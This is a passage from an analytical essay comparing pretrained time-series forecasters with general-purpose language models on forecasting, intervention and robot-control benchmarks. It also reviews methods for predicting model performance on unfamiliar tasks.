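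The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. According to the survey, a decisive comparison would use the same data, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds for each version, and report the uncertainty in the difference between versions. None of the experiments above does all of this.

### Ordinary series in 2025 and 2026

*Zero Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared four pretrained time-series forecasters, including Chronos and TimesFM, with general models for other kinds of data: GPT for text, Whisper for audio and ViT for images. Simple adapters converted the series into a form each model could take, without any fine-tuning. The pretrained forecasters did best on most of the nine data sets, but GPT was competitive and sometimes beat them.

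Ahamed and colleagues report newer results from TFRBench, a benchmark that requires models to produce both forecasts and reasoning. Its ten data sets include electricity use, car parts, taxi rides and data on Apple and Amazon. The averages and medians below cover all ten.

| Model | Average MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 1.00 |
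| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| ARIMA | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.56 | 1.50 |

Chronos-2 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every one of the ten data sets except electricity. ARIMA was more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on six data sets, and had a higher average error only because it did very badly on road traffic and taxi rides. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a lower MASE on seven data sets.

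Smaller language models can do worse than forecasting zero every time. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MUSE-Bench, which has 14 data sets and scores errors relative to seasonal naive. Chronos-2 scored 0.73, and forecasting zero every time scored 4.59. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, open-weight language models with about 26 and 27 billion parameters, scored 9.95 and 8.52. Errors that large suggest that the models often got the scale or format of the answer badly wrong. MUSE-Bench included no leading commercial models, so it is a poor guide to how well those can forecast.

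On the same benchmark, Time-LLM, CALF and AutoTimes all did worse than seasonal naive. These are trained systems with language models inside, and their text inputs come mostly from the series itself. Asking Qwen3.6 to revise Chronos-2's forecasts using news and events was unreliable. It lowered the error by 6% on US stocks but raised it by 12% on retail sales.

### Forecasting the effect of an intervention

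Specialist models are still ahead on ordinary series, but *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) found a kind of forecasting where language models lead. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out from a series' history how outside factors affect it, and then forecast what happens when someone changes those factors.

The 37,665 tasks start from 100 series produced by simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The researchers added the effects of one to five covariates to these series, using formulas they wrote. Each history contains 1 to 64 events in which the covariates temporarily leave their usual values and the series responds. The model also receives the covariates' future values. In a Replay task, the next event repeats an earlier one. In a Novel task, the covariates go well beyond their past range.

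Suppose a server normally draws 126 watts. Under one of the formulas, doubling its clock speed raises this to 148 watts, and multiplying the speed by eight raises it to 281. Each additional multiple of the normal speed adds about 22 watts. If the next event repeats the eightfold increase, a model can copy the earlier response. If it multiplies the speed by thirteen, the answer is 392 watts, which a model can reach only by working out the rule. A thirteenfold increase is unrealistic for a real processor, but the benchmark doesn't test physics. The language models saw placeholder names such as "target_1", so they couldn't use knowledge of servers.

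Ashok and colleagues report a skill score like that of fev-bench, but measured against repeating the last observed value:

$$
\text{skill} = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E_i}{E_i^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/n}
$$

$E_i$ is the model's error on task $i$, and $E_i^{\text{naive}}$ is the error of the naive forecast. The researchers divide the first by the second and keep each ratio between 0.01 and 100. If a model halves the naive error on one task and cuts it to an eighth on another, the geometric mean of the ratios is a quarter and the skill is 75%. A score of 0 means no improvement over the naive forecast, and a negative score means the model did worse. Near-perfect forecasts have a lot of influence on the score. For example, ratios of 0.01 and 1 on two tasks give a skill of 90%, even though the model did not improve on the naive forecast in the second task.

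The table shows the two language models at their higher reasoning setting, three pretrained forecasters and two methods fitted to each history.

| Model | All tasks | Replay | Novel | Seconds per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% | 355 |
| t0-gamma | 64.5% | 77.3% | about 44% | 0.04 |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | about 75% | about 42% | 0.42 |
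| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% | 0.08 |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% | 0.002 |

The approximate figures are calculated from other published scores. Claude's error was about 23% lower than t0-gamma's, the best specialist. The scoring put the language models at a disadvantage because they gave only a median, while the pretrained forecasters gave nine quantiles. On a measure that uses only the median, Claude's error was 34% lower.

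Every model did much worse on Novel tasks than on Replay tasks, with skill ranging from 48% to 85% on Replay and from −7% to 50% on Novel. A good score on repeated interventions is therefore weak evidence of a good score on new ones. For example, TS-ICL was ahead of t0-gamma on Replay but about 20 points behind it on Novel.

Ashok and colleagues don't give prices, but running all 37,665 tasks one after another would take Claude about 118 days and t0-gamma 27 minutes. The comparison isn't exact, because the language models ran on their developers' or cloud providers' servers and the pretrained forecasters ran on a single graphics processor. Still, a retailer that forecasts a million products every night could not use a language model this way, though a planner comparing a few scenarios could.

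### How hard the new interventions are

Some Novel tasks require extreme extrapolation. The researchers added between 5 and 12 to the largest past multiple of a covariate, which could be as high as eight. Two road-traffic series that record lost time use an exponential formula, so a multiple of eight adds about 13,000 to the series and a multiple of thirteen adds more than 3 million, a scenario few planners would need to forecast. In the water network, a typical series rises by about 27% at a multiple of eight and by 36% to 48% at multiples of thirteen to twenty. All models lost much less skill there between Replay and Novel.

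Other tasks don't contain enough information. When five covariates always move together and the history has only one or two events, no method can determine how much each covariate contributes. With a single covariate, both language models had a skill of 75% on Novel tasks, far ahead of every other model. With five, Claude's skill fell to 19% and Gemini's to 15%, while t0-gamma's was 27%. Skill on Novel tasks was higher when there were more events, rising from 24% with the fewest to 58% with the most for Claude, and from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2.

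### Where language models win and lose

The results by simulator give the best clue to what language models are good at.

| Simulator | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best pretrained forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 88.1% | 83.7% | 77.0% (TS-ICL) |
| Data centre | 75.1% | 73.0% | 61.1% (TS-ICL) |
| Power grid | 58.7% | 52.4% | 58.4% (t0-gamma) |
| Water network | 45.9% | 52.0% | 59.1% (t0-gamma) |

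In the road-traffic and data-centre tasks, many interventions change the series by a large factor, so most of the error depends on whether the model has found the rule. In the water network, interventions change the series much less, so more of the error comes from forecasting the series' own rises and falls, which pretrained forecasters are trained to do. This would also explain why the same forecasters do best on TFRBench, where there is usually no exact rule to find.

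GPT-4 showed a similar split in 2023, when it could continue clean artificial patterns but did badly on noisy series. The effects in WhatIf-Bench contain no noise, so a model that can reason step by step may be able to work out the rule behind them from a few events and then calculate with it. Gemini's skill rose from 58% to 70% when it used more reasoning, which fits this explanation. Claude gained only 2 points, from a higher start.

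To forecast a noisy series, a model has to combine hundreds or thousands of slightly informative values and determine how much weight to give the latest ones. A network trained on a trillion time points has had far more training in this than a language model. Long histories may also put some language models at a disadvantage. On Novel tasks, Gemini's skill fell from 52% to 35% when the history grew from about 4,000 steps to about 8,000, while TimesFM-3's fell from 51% to 45%.

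Language models should also have an advantage when the useful information is in words, such as a notice that a road will close on Monday. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) cites work in which language models with further training rivalled or beat human forecasters at predicting events from written evidence. But Qwen3.6's revisions were unreliable, so a model with this skill may not be able to combine it with extending a series. Text can still improve numerical forecasts. In MUSE-Bench, all four trained systems that read outside information did better with it, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers supplied irrelevant or wrongly dated text.

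Language models may also lead on WhatIf-Bench because the specialists are still weak at using covariates, which most pretrained forecasters learned to do only recently. Adding noise to the simulated effects would help to separate the two explanations. If language models lead because they can find exact rules, their lead should shrink as the noise grows. If it stays the same, the specialists' handling of covariates is the more likely cause. Ashok and colleagues list noise among the conditions they have not tested.

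## Whether the findings carry over to other abilities

The evidence so far concerns series of numbers. Using it to judge how a model will handle legal work, programming or a robot takes a further argument, which has three premises:

1. Developers train pretrained forecasters and language models in much the same way, by having a network predict parts of sequences from a large, mixed collection.
2. Both kinds of model adapt to a new task through in-context learning, with their weights fixed.
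3. The conditions under which reuse works in forecasting follow from those two facts, and not from anything peculiar to time series.

If all three are true, general-purpose models should succeed and fail on unfamiliar tasks in the same pattern as forecasters do on unfamiliar series.

The first two premises are fairly well supported. Chronos uses a standard language-model architecture, and attention heads copy from the context in both time-series models and language models.

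The third premise is harder to support. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) defends something close to it for language models. It compares their quirks with people's back pain and love of fatty foods, which arise because people now live in conditions different from those they adapted to. Language models adapted to predicting the next word of Internet text, so the paper predicts that they will do better when the right answer is a probable string of words, even on a task with only one right answer, such as forming an acronym. It also predicts that they will do better when the question is more probable, but that this effect will be smaller.

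Even within forecasting, models with similar training can behave differently. N-BEATS and DeepAR learned from the same 100,000 series, but only N-BEATS transferred well. The experiments with linear functions and tables suggest that variety in the training tasks matters outside time series, but they used much simpler models than today's language models.

### What general-purpose models have that forecasters lack

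A forecaster that receives only numbers has to infer its task from them, so it can't tell a savings balance from a filling reservoir. A user can tell a language model that the water will stop rising at the spillway. Such a description can replace much of the context if the user knows what to mention.

Premise 1 also describes only the first stage of a current model's training. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Developers can use it to train a model on tasks that are rare in text, so the text alone doesn't fully show what the model can do.

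Language models can also reason at length before they answer, and they can run code or use other tools. How much reasoning helps depends on the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on groups of closely related questions that people find easy, and counts a group as solved only if a model answers every question in it correctly every time. On mathematical and symbolic questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 97.5% of the groups at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. On questions about images, it solved 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low effort, apparently because more reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the image.

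The breadth of the training data is the hardest difference to weigh. A language model's data touch on almost everything people write about, so few tasks are completely new to it. This should make some failures rarer than in forecasting, but it also makes the argument harder to test, because nearly any success could come from similar examples in the data.

On balance, these differences suggest that forecasting results understate how well a general-purpose model can handle other unfamiliar tasks, because the differences give it several ways to succeed where its original training data are sparse.

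### Five predictions

The argument is only useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out false. Five of them follow from the forecasting results.

| Finding in forecasting | Prediction for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| TimesFM had a small extra advantage on page views, which dominated its training data | Performance follows familiarity |
| Given enough training data, classical methods caught up with reuse on 14 of 30 data sets | Specialists lead where task data are plentiful |
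| Pretrained forecasters expected a decline after growth had levelled off | Performance falls on altered or unseen variants of a task |
| TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 69–79% of outcomes in January 2026 | Confidence outruns accuracy |
| Small transformers began to work far outside their training range once their tasks were varied enough | Abilities can appear abruptly |

### Familiarity and coverage

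The older evidence on familiarity comes largely from models that connect images with text. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept occurred in a model's training data with how well the model recognised it. Each equal improvement in performance required exponentially more data. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird species adds ten points of accuracy, adding another ten points takes 10,000 pictures in total. Models did significantly worse on concepts that never occurred in their training data. Much of their apparent zero-shot ability therefore came from familiarity with the concepts being tested.

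Counting examples is less informative about a model that has had further training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a pretrained model needs for that later stage to work. The simplest way to improve on a pretrained model is to draw $N$ answers from it and keep the best, which works if someone can check the answers. They prove that its success depends on a quantity they call the coverage profile:

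$$
\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]
$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer from a reliable source $\pi$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model. The profile $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of the source's answers whose probability under the model is at least $N$ times lower than under the source. A lower value is better, and after about $N$ attempts the remaining failure rate is roughly $\text{Cov}_N$.

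Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering a question correctly. A hundred attempts will include a correct answer about 10% of the time, and 5,000 attempts will include one more than 99% of the time. If the chance is 1 in a billion, even 5,000 attempts will almost never include one. Reinforcement learning faces a similar problem, since it can only reward good answers that the model sometimes gives. Chen, Huang and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

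Once good answers are likely enough, later training can make them common, and the number of examples in the original data matters less. But the theory assumes that the pretraining data cover the task, and it gives users no way to check whether they do. Even the average prediction error on text is an unreliable sign of coverage. In one experiment on finding routes through graphs, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that this error kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

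Coverage also depends on whether the training data included similar answers, even if the subject is new. For example, a command to a robot arm can be a short list of coordinates, and a model that has learned to click on the right part of a screenshot has already learned to write coordinates. Dividing a task into steps also helps. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of being right, about one attempt in a thousand gets them all right. But a model that can check each step and repeat it when necessary will finish after about 20 tries at single steps on average.

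Current models show the effect of familiarity most clearly in their wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and found that in 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Some models, for example, gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. *Embers of Autoregression* gave reason to expect this kind of error three years earlier. Such errors are now minor compared with misread images, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

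### Specialists and general-purpose models on robots

The most extensive comparison so far between specialist models and a general-purpose model is in robot control. The specialists are usually vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Google built the first one in 2023 by training a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

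*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with 40 specialist models on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra saw three camera views and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary software with no learned parts worked out how to move the arm there. Each task had 50 trials. The table gives success rates for Astra, two of the leading specialists and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

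| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 0.9% |

Astra did best on tasks where the main difficulty was understanding the instruction. It arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no specialist reached 5%. In a mahjong-based task, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, whereas GalaxeaVLA succeeded in 90% of trials. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it received a written description of each task and its scoring, and the specialists did not.

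This looks like the pattern in forecasting, with the general-purpose model ahead on varied tasks and specialists ahead on tasks where practice helps. But Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *JustRUA* that much of Astra's weakness came from the software around it. They kept all the images from an attempt instead of the last two sets, and stopped each movement after 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again. They also added depth estimates and let the model run code to calculate positions.

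These changes raised Astra's overall score, which includes partial credit, from 29.7 to 50.3. Its precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, and its score on long sequences rose from 21.5 to 52.2. GalaxeaVLA had scored 28.3 on precision and 44.1 on long sequences. The new scores come from 111 trials, compared with 2,100 for the leaderboard, so the precision result is best treated as a tie with GalaxeaVLA. Each attempt cost at least $12.

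Later comparisons also mostly favour the general-purpose models. In October, Nvidia reported that Astra succeeded on 74.8% of trials in another benchmark, compared with 51% for specialist models (Song, *OpenAI Scraps Its Robotics Team*, 2026). Astra's success rate was 66.3% when it generated the movements directly, without a coding agent's software. By late November, language models ranked first and second in an index that combines many robot benchmarks (Playground, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

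Two studies of physical tasks found exceptions. A small pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) concluded that specialists still had the advantage in physical execution. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra beat the baselines on only 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, even with ready-made controllers for the robot's body. Thirty seconds of simulated walking also took nearly three hours, because the simulation paused during each of the 250 calls to the model and each call took about 40 seconds.

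None of this refutes the prediction, because robot data are scarce. Shao (2026) recalls in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI gave up an earlier robotics effort in 2020 partly for that reason. Time-series data are plentiful, and specialists still lead in most ordinary forecasting. This contrast with robotics is roughly what the prediction implies, though the two fields differ in many other ways.

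Researchers could test this directly by training a specialist on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations of a single robot task and seeing how many it needs to match Astra. They can't get this number from the leaderboard, because its specialists differ in design as well as in training data.

### Small changes to easy tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models that can answer a question can also answer slightly different versions of it. The benchmark has 136 original questions, each with three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. Every model answered each question six times.

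For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four of those six answers, chosen at random, would all be right. If $c$ of the six were right, this is

$$
\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}
$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from those six are all correct is only a third. Multiplying this chance across the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

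The score is lower mainly because the models had more chances to fail, so it does not confirm that performance falls on altered tasks. The variants were about as hard as the originals, and an original was no more likely than its variants to be the question a model failed most. Both were new when the researchers wrote them, so the originals had no advantage of familiarity.

The failures still matter when judging a model from a few examples, because success on three similar questions is weaker evidence about a fourth for a model than for a person. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four questions had any failures, usually only one question caused them, and the models answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

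How hard people find a question is also a poor guide to whether models will get it wrong. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which models did poorly. The researchers chose questions that at least one model got wrong, so this correlation may not hold for easy questions in general.

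Robot experiments offer a better parallel to distribution shift, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took eight versions of a picking task that Astra had solved and changed what Astra saw or how its commands worked, without explaining the change. Astra solved all eight with the images upside down, six with the images mirrored, four with the directions of movement reversed, and three with random errors of about 10 cm added to every movement.

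These are single attempts on tasks selected because Astra had succeeded on them, so chance may account for part of the drop. Still, the model sometimes corrected itself. In one successful attempt with reversed directions, it wrote that it had confused forwards and backwards. A forecasting model can similarly adapt to a break that appears in its context, but it can't take an action and observe the result.

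Unfamiliar rules don't always cause failure, either. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover. So the prediction holds only loosely for the best models, which can handle many large changes but still fail on small ones that people would barely notice.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A forecasting model's confidence is easier to check than a language model's, because a language model usually answers in words instead of giving an interval. Researchers studying language models therefore have to look for signs of uncertainty.

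Kelly and colleagues had another language model label the wrong answers. Only 4% of them avoided giving a definite answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A second model repeated the labelling and found less doubt overall, but the three companies ranked in the same order.

These figures show that models often give wrong answers without warning. They don't show that Anthropic's models are better at recognising their mistakes, because nobody labelled which right answers expressed doubt. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and expresses doubt in 40% of its wrong answers. If it also expresses doubt in 10% of its right answers, then 17% of its doubtful answers are wrong, and the doubt is a useful warning. If it expresses doubt in 40% of its right answers, only 5% of its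 doubtful answers are wrong, the same rate as for its other answers.

Gruver and colleagues suspected that training on human ratings makes a model's probabilities less reliable. If so, a general-purpose model could be more overconfident than a forecaster, though a developer could also train it to express doubt at the right times. The comparison with forecasting gives no reason to trust a confident answer, but we can't use it to estimate how overconfident a given model is.

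### Sudden gains

Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly as models improve or only seem to because of all-or-nothing scoring, as may have happened with GPT-3's ability to add numbers.

The robot results allow a partial check on whether a smaller difference at each step could explain a large difference in completed tasks. Using the same software, GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of the RoboDojo trials and Astra completed 22.5%. If every task had ten steps, each equally likely to succeed, per-step success rates of 62% and 86% would produce these figures. Partial credit for each completed step would then average 16% for GPT-5.5 and 48% for Astra, about a threefold difference. Their actual partial-credit scores were 1.1 and 29.0, a 26-fold difference, about the same as for full success.

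All-or-nothing scoring of whole tasks therefore can't explain this gap, but RoboDojo's partial credit is coarse. In one task, the robot scores nothing until it has lifted an object 10 cm, so a model could get much better at approaching objects without scoring higher. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between the two models. Earlier research by Anthropic found more gradual progress on another set of tasks. Successive models completed more of the intermediate steps, while their rate of full success stayed between 0 and 5.5%.

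Other measures rose just as quickly in the autumn of 2026. Playground estimates each system's odds of beating π0, an older robot model. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds did not measurably improve in the year to August, then rose 21-fold in three months. An increase that large would take a system from winning half the time to winning about 95% of the time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Strikes Embodied Models Again* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that when the company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with real robots, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Those failures, though good evidence about the earlier models, were a poor guide to what the next one could do.

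Some sudden gains come from changes in how people use a model. Wang, Dang and colleagues raised Astra's score by 20 points without changing its weights. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) likewise found that tests with standard step limits can seriously understate what Astra can do. It also found that Astra controls a robot better by choosing gripper positions than by setting every joint angle. A poor result may mean that nobody has yet found a suitable way to connect the model to the task.

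This prediction has the best support of the five, but the forecasting findings do little to explain the gains. GPT-5.5's developer also trains on very broad data, yet the model failed almost completely. Showing that a threshold in task diversity separates it from Astra would require evidence that the training tasks became more varied between the two models, and outsiders can't examine those tasks.

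### How surprising the robot results were

Astra's performance surprised people who worked on robots. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and wrote that current models could not control humanoid robots without a separately trained controller. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" but that it was not yet very useful.

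In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) described a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Before each of the ten tasks, the models had five practice attempts in different rooms, and they could keep the notes and code they wrote. Their weights stayed the same, so this was still a form of in-context learning. But the score measures what a model can do after a little practice, and a first attempt might have gone much worse.

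Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. All the models walked to their goal every time. Whether the walking result contradicts Anthropic's finding depends on how much of the balancing and stepping the simulator's software handled.

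### Whether anyone can show that a model was not trained for a task

These results would be the best evidence of broad transfer if the models had never trained on robots. Wang and colleagues write that leading models can now control robots "without any robot-specific training". Zhang, Wang and colleagues claim only that, for their evaluation, nobody trained the model on robots or on the tasks. They can't confirm whether OpenAI had done so earlier.

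OpenAI's account supports the idea that the ability was a surprise. The company told Shao that its researchers began 2026 expecting to build robot control on video models, which must represent how objects move to some extent. They later found that general-purpose models could control robots directly. OpenAI then closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group.

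A company can be surprised by how well a model does and still have trained it on relevant data. Ifeng's *Just After Offering Salaries of 3.3 Million Yuan* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been building a laboratory to collect robot data since February 2025, and that about 100 people worked there in three shifts. OpenAI could have trained Astra on some of these data, and its account of the discovery doesn't rule that out, though these facts don't show that it did.

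Astra's results offer some indirect evidence that it learned mainly from material other than robot demonstrations. Training on many demonstrations should help most with grasping and precise movement, which were its weakest areas in September, and it was strongest at interpreting instructions and images. However, a small amount of robot data could have taught it the command format without making its movements precise.

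Whether the findings carry over depends largely on what counts as training for a task. Astra may never have seen RoboDojo or that type of robot arm, but it had trained extensively on using computers. Wang and colleagues compare computer use with robot control. In both, the model looks at an image, chooses a position, acts and looks again. *Robot-Use Agents* also treats robots as one more tool that language models may soon be able to operate. If this is right, Astra's success resembles that of a forecasting model on a new series whose trends and cycles it has seen in other data. Astra would still have transferred its skills to a new task, but one more similar to its training than the change from text to robots suggests.

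Outsiders could learn more by testing models on invented robots that no training data can include, with unusual limbs or controls that follow an arbitrary rule. Reversing the directions of movement was a simple version of this test. Such tests would show whether a model can learn to control a new body from the context, even if its training included other robots. Only a developer could settle the original question, by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without. For models released after September, the claim needs stronger evidence, because developers now know that people test their models on robots and have a reason to train for it.

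## Estimating performance on an unfamiliar task

The five predictions in the previous section suggest where a general-purpose model is likely to do well or badly, but someone deciding whether to use one also needs an estimate of how often it will succeed. Evaluators can extrapolate from the model's scores on other benchmarks, compare the task's demands with the model's abilities, or run a small pilot.

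### Extrapolating from other benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few scores can predict many. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on standard benchmarks. They used 77 models.
2. Summarise each model's scores in a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models. Three numbers captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%.
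3. Take models that have already attempted the target task and fit an S-shaped curve that relates these numbers to their results.
4. Use the curve to predict the new model's result from its own three numbers.

The curves were fitted to weaker models and tested on stronger ones. On two benchmarks that require a model to act over many steps, they accurately predicted GPT-4's score from the scores of models that did much worse. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) later used the same kind of curve to forecast scores in software engineering and cybersecurity.

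Step 3 is difficult for an unfamiliar task because it needs other models' results on that task. Ruan and colleagues suggest testing 10 to 20 models. Their method predicts how a new model will perform on a task where other models have already been tested, which is easier than predicting how a known model will perform on a new task.

A successor, BenchPress, fills the gaps in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23% of the scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) describe it in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They first convert each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, which makes a rise from 50% to 60% count as much as one from 90% to 93%. They then rescale every benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ becomes

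$$
\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + u_m \cdot v_b
$$

$\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average score on the benchmarks where its score is known. If the model usually scores one standard deviation above other models, the starting guess is that it will do so on this benchmark too. The second term corrects for the model's particular strengths, such as being better at coding than at searching the web. It multiplies two fitted numbers for the model by the two corresponding numbers for the benchmark and adds the products.

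When the researchers hid about half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These last three figures understate the error because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the median over all 30 is roughly the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 predicted scores. The 4.6-point figure covers only hidden scores, so it is a safer guide.

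Predictions were worse when few models had scores on the target benchmark, when no other benchmark correlated closely with it, or when the model was unlike the others. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject made no significant difference, just as a shared domain gave no advantage in the table study. Disagreement between several prediction methods is a useful sign that a prediction may be unreliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this disagreement and the amount of available data to pick out the most reliable fifth of the predictions, which had a median error of 1.8 points.

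BenchPress's developers have not tested it on robotics or scientific simulators, and every benchmark in their table has scores from at least eight models. Predictions can fail badly when a benchmark has fewer scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which uses a pretrained network to fill in missing scores, describes a benchmark with only two earlier scores, where a new model scored 15 standard deviations above the mean of those two.

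If no model has attempted a task, evaluators have to predict performance from a description of the task. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did this for mathematics problems in different languages, leaving out one language at a time and predicting the scores from that language's features. The error was 3.2 points for a language's average difficulty and 6.0 points for a particular model's score. The language features accounted for 92% of the differences between languages but only 23% of the differences specific to one model in one language. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English when the method predicted 75%. Such a method is therefore better at identifying hard tasks than at identifying which model will fail. Even the "new" tasks in this test were familiar kinds of mathematics problem.

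Evaluators can also ask a language model to guess the score. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models, its median error was 3.5 points with real model and benchmark names and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped it recall published results, which don't exist for an unfamiliar task.

### Rating the demands of the task

A benchmark score combines many skills, so it doesn't show which of them a new task will test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe each question by what it requires:

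1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates the question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, following written rubrics. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.
2. The model under test answers 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.
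3. For each scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher and fit a curve of success against demand. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. They also train a classifier on the ratings and the model's results. From the ratings of a new question, it estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

In the later *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a small DeepSeek model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. The model got 90.5% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where a typical question demands levels 2 and 1. It got 13.3% right on the hard problems in OlymMATH, which reach levels 4 and 5.

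The researchers scored the classifier by the probability that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares this classifier with two that use the text of the question. The scores are averages over 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
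|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were the most reliable on unfamiliar questions. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average, although the classifier was less accurate at identifying which questions a model would get wrong.

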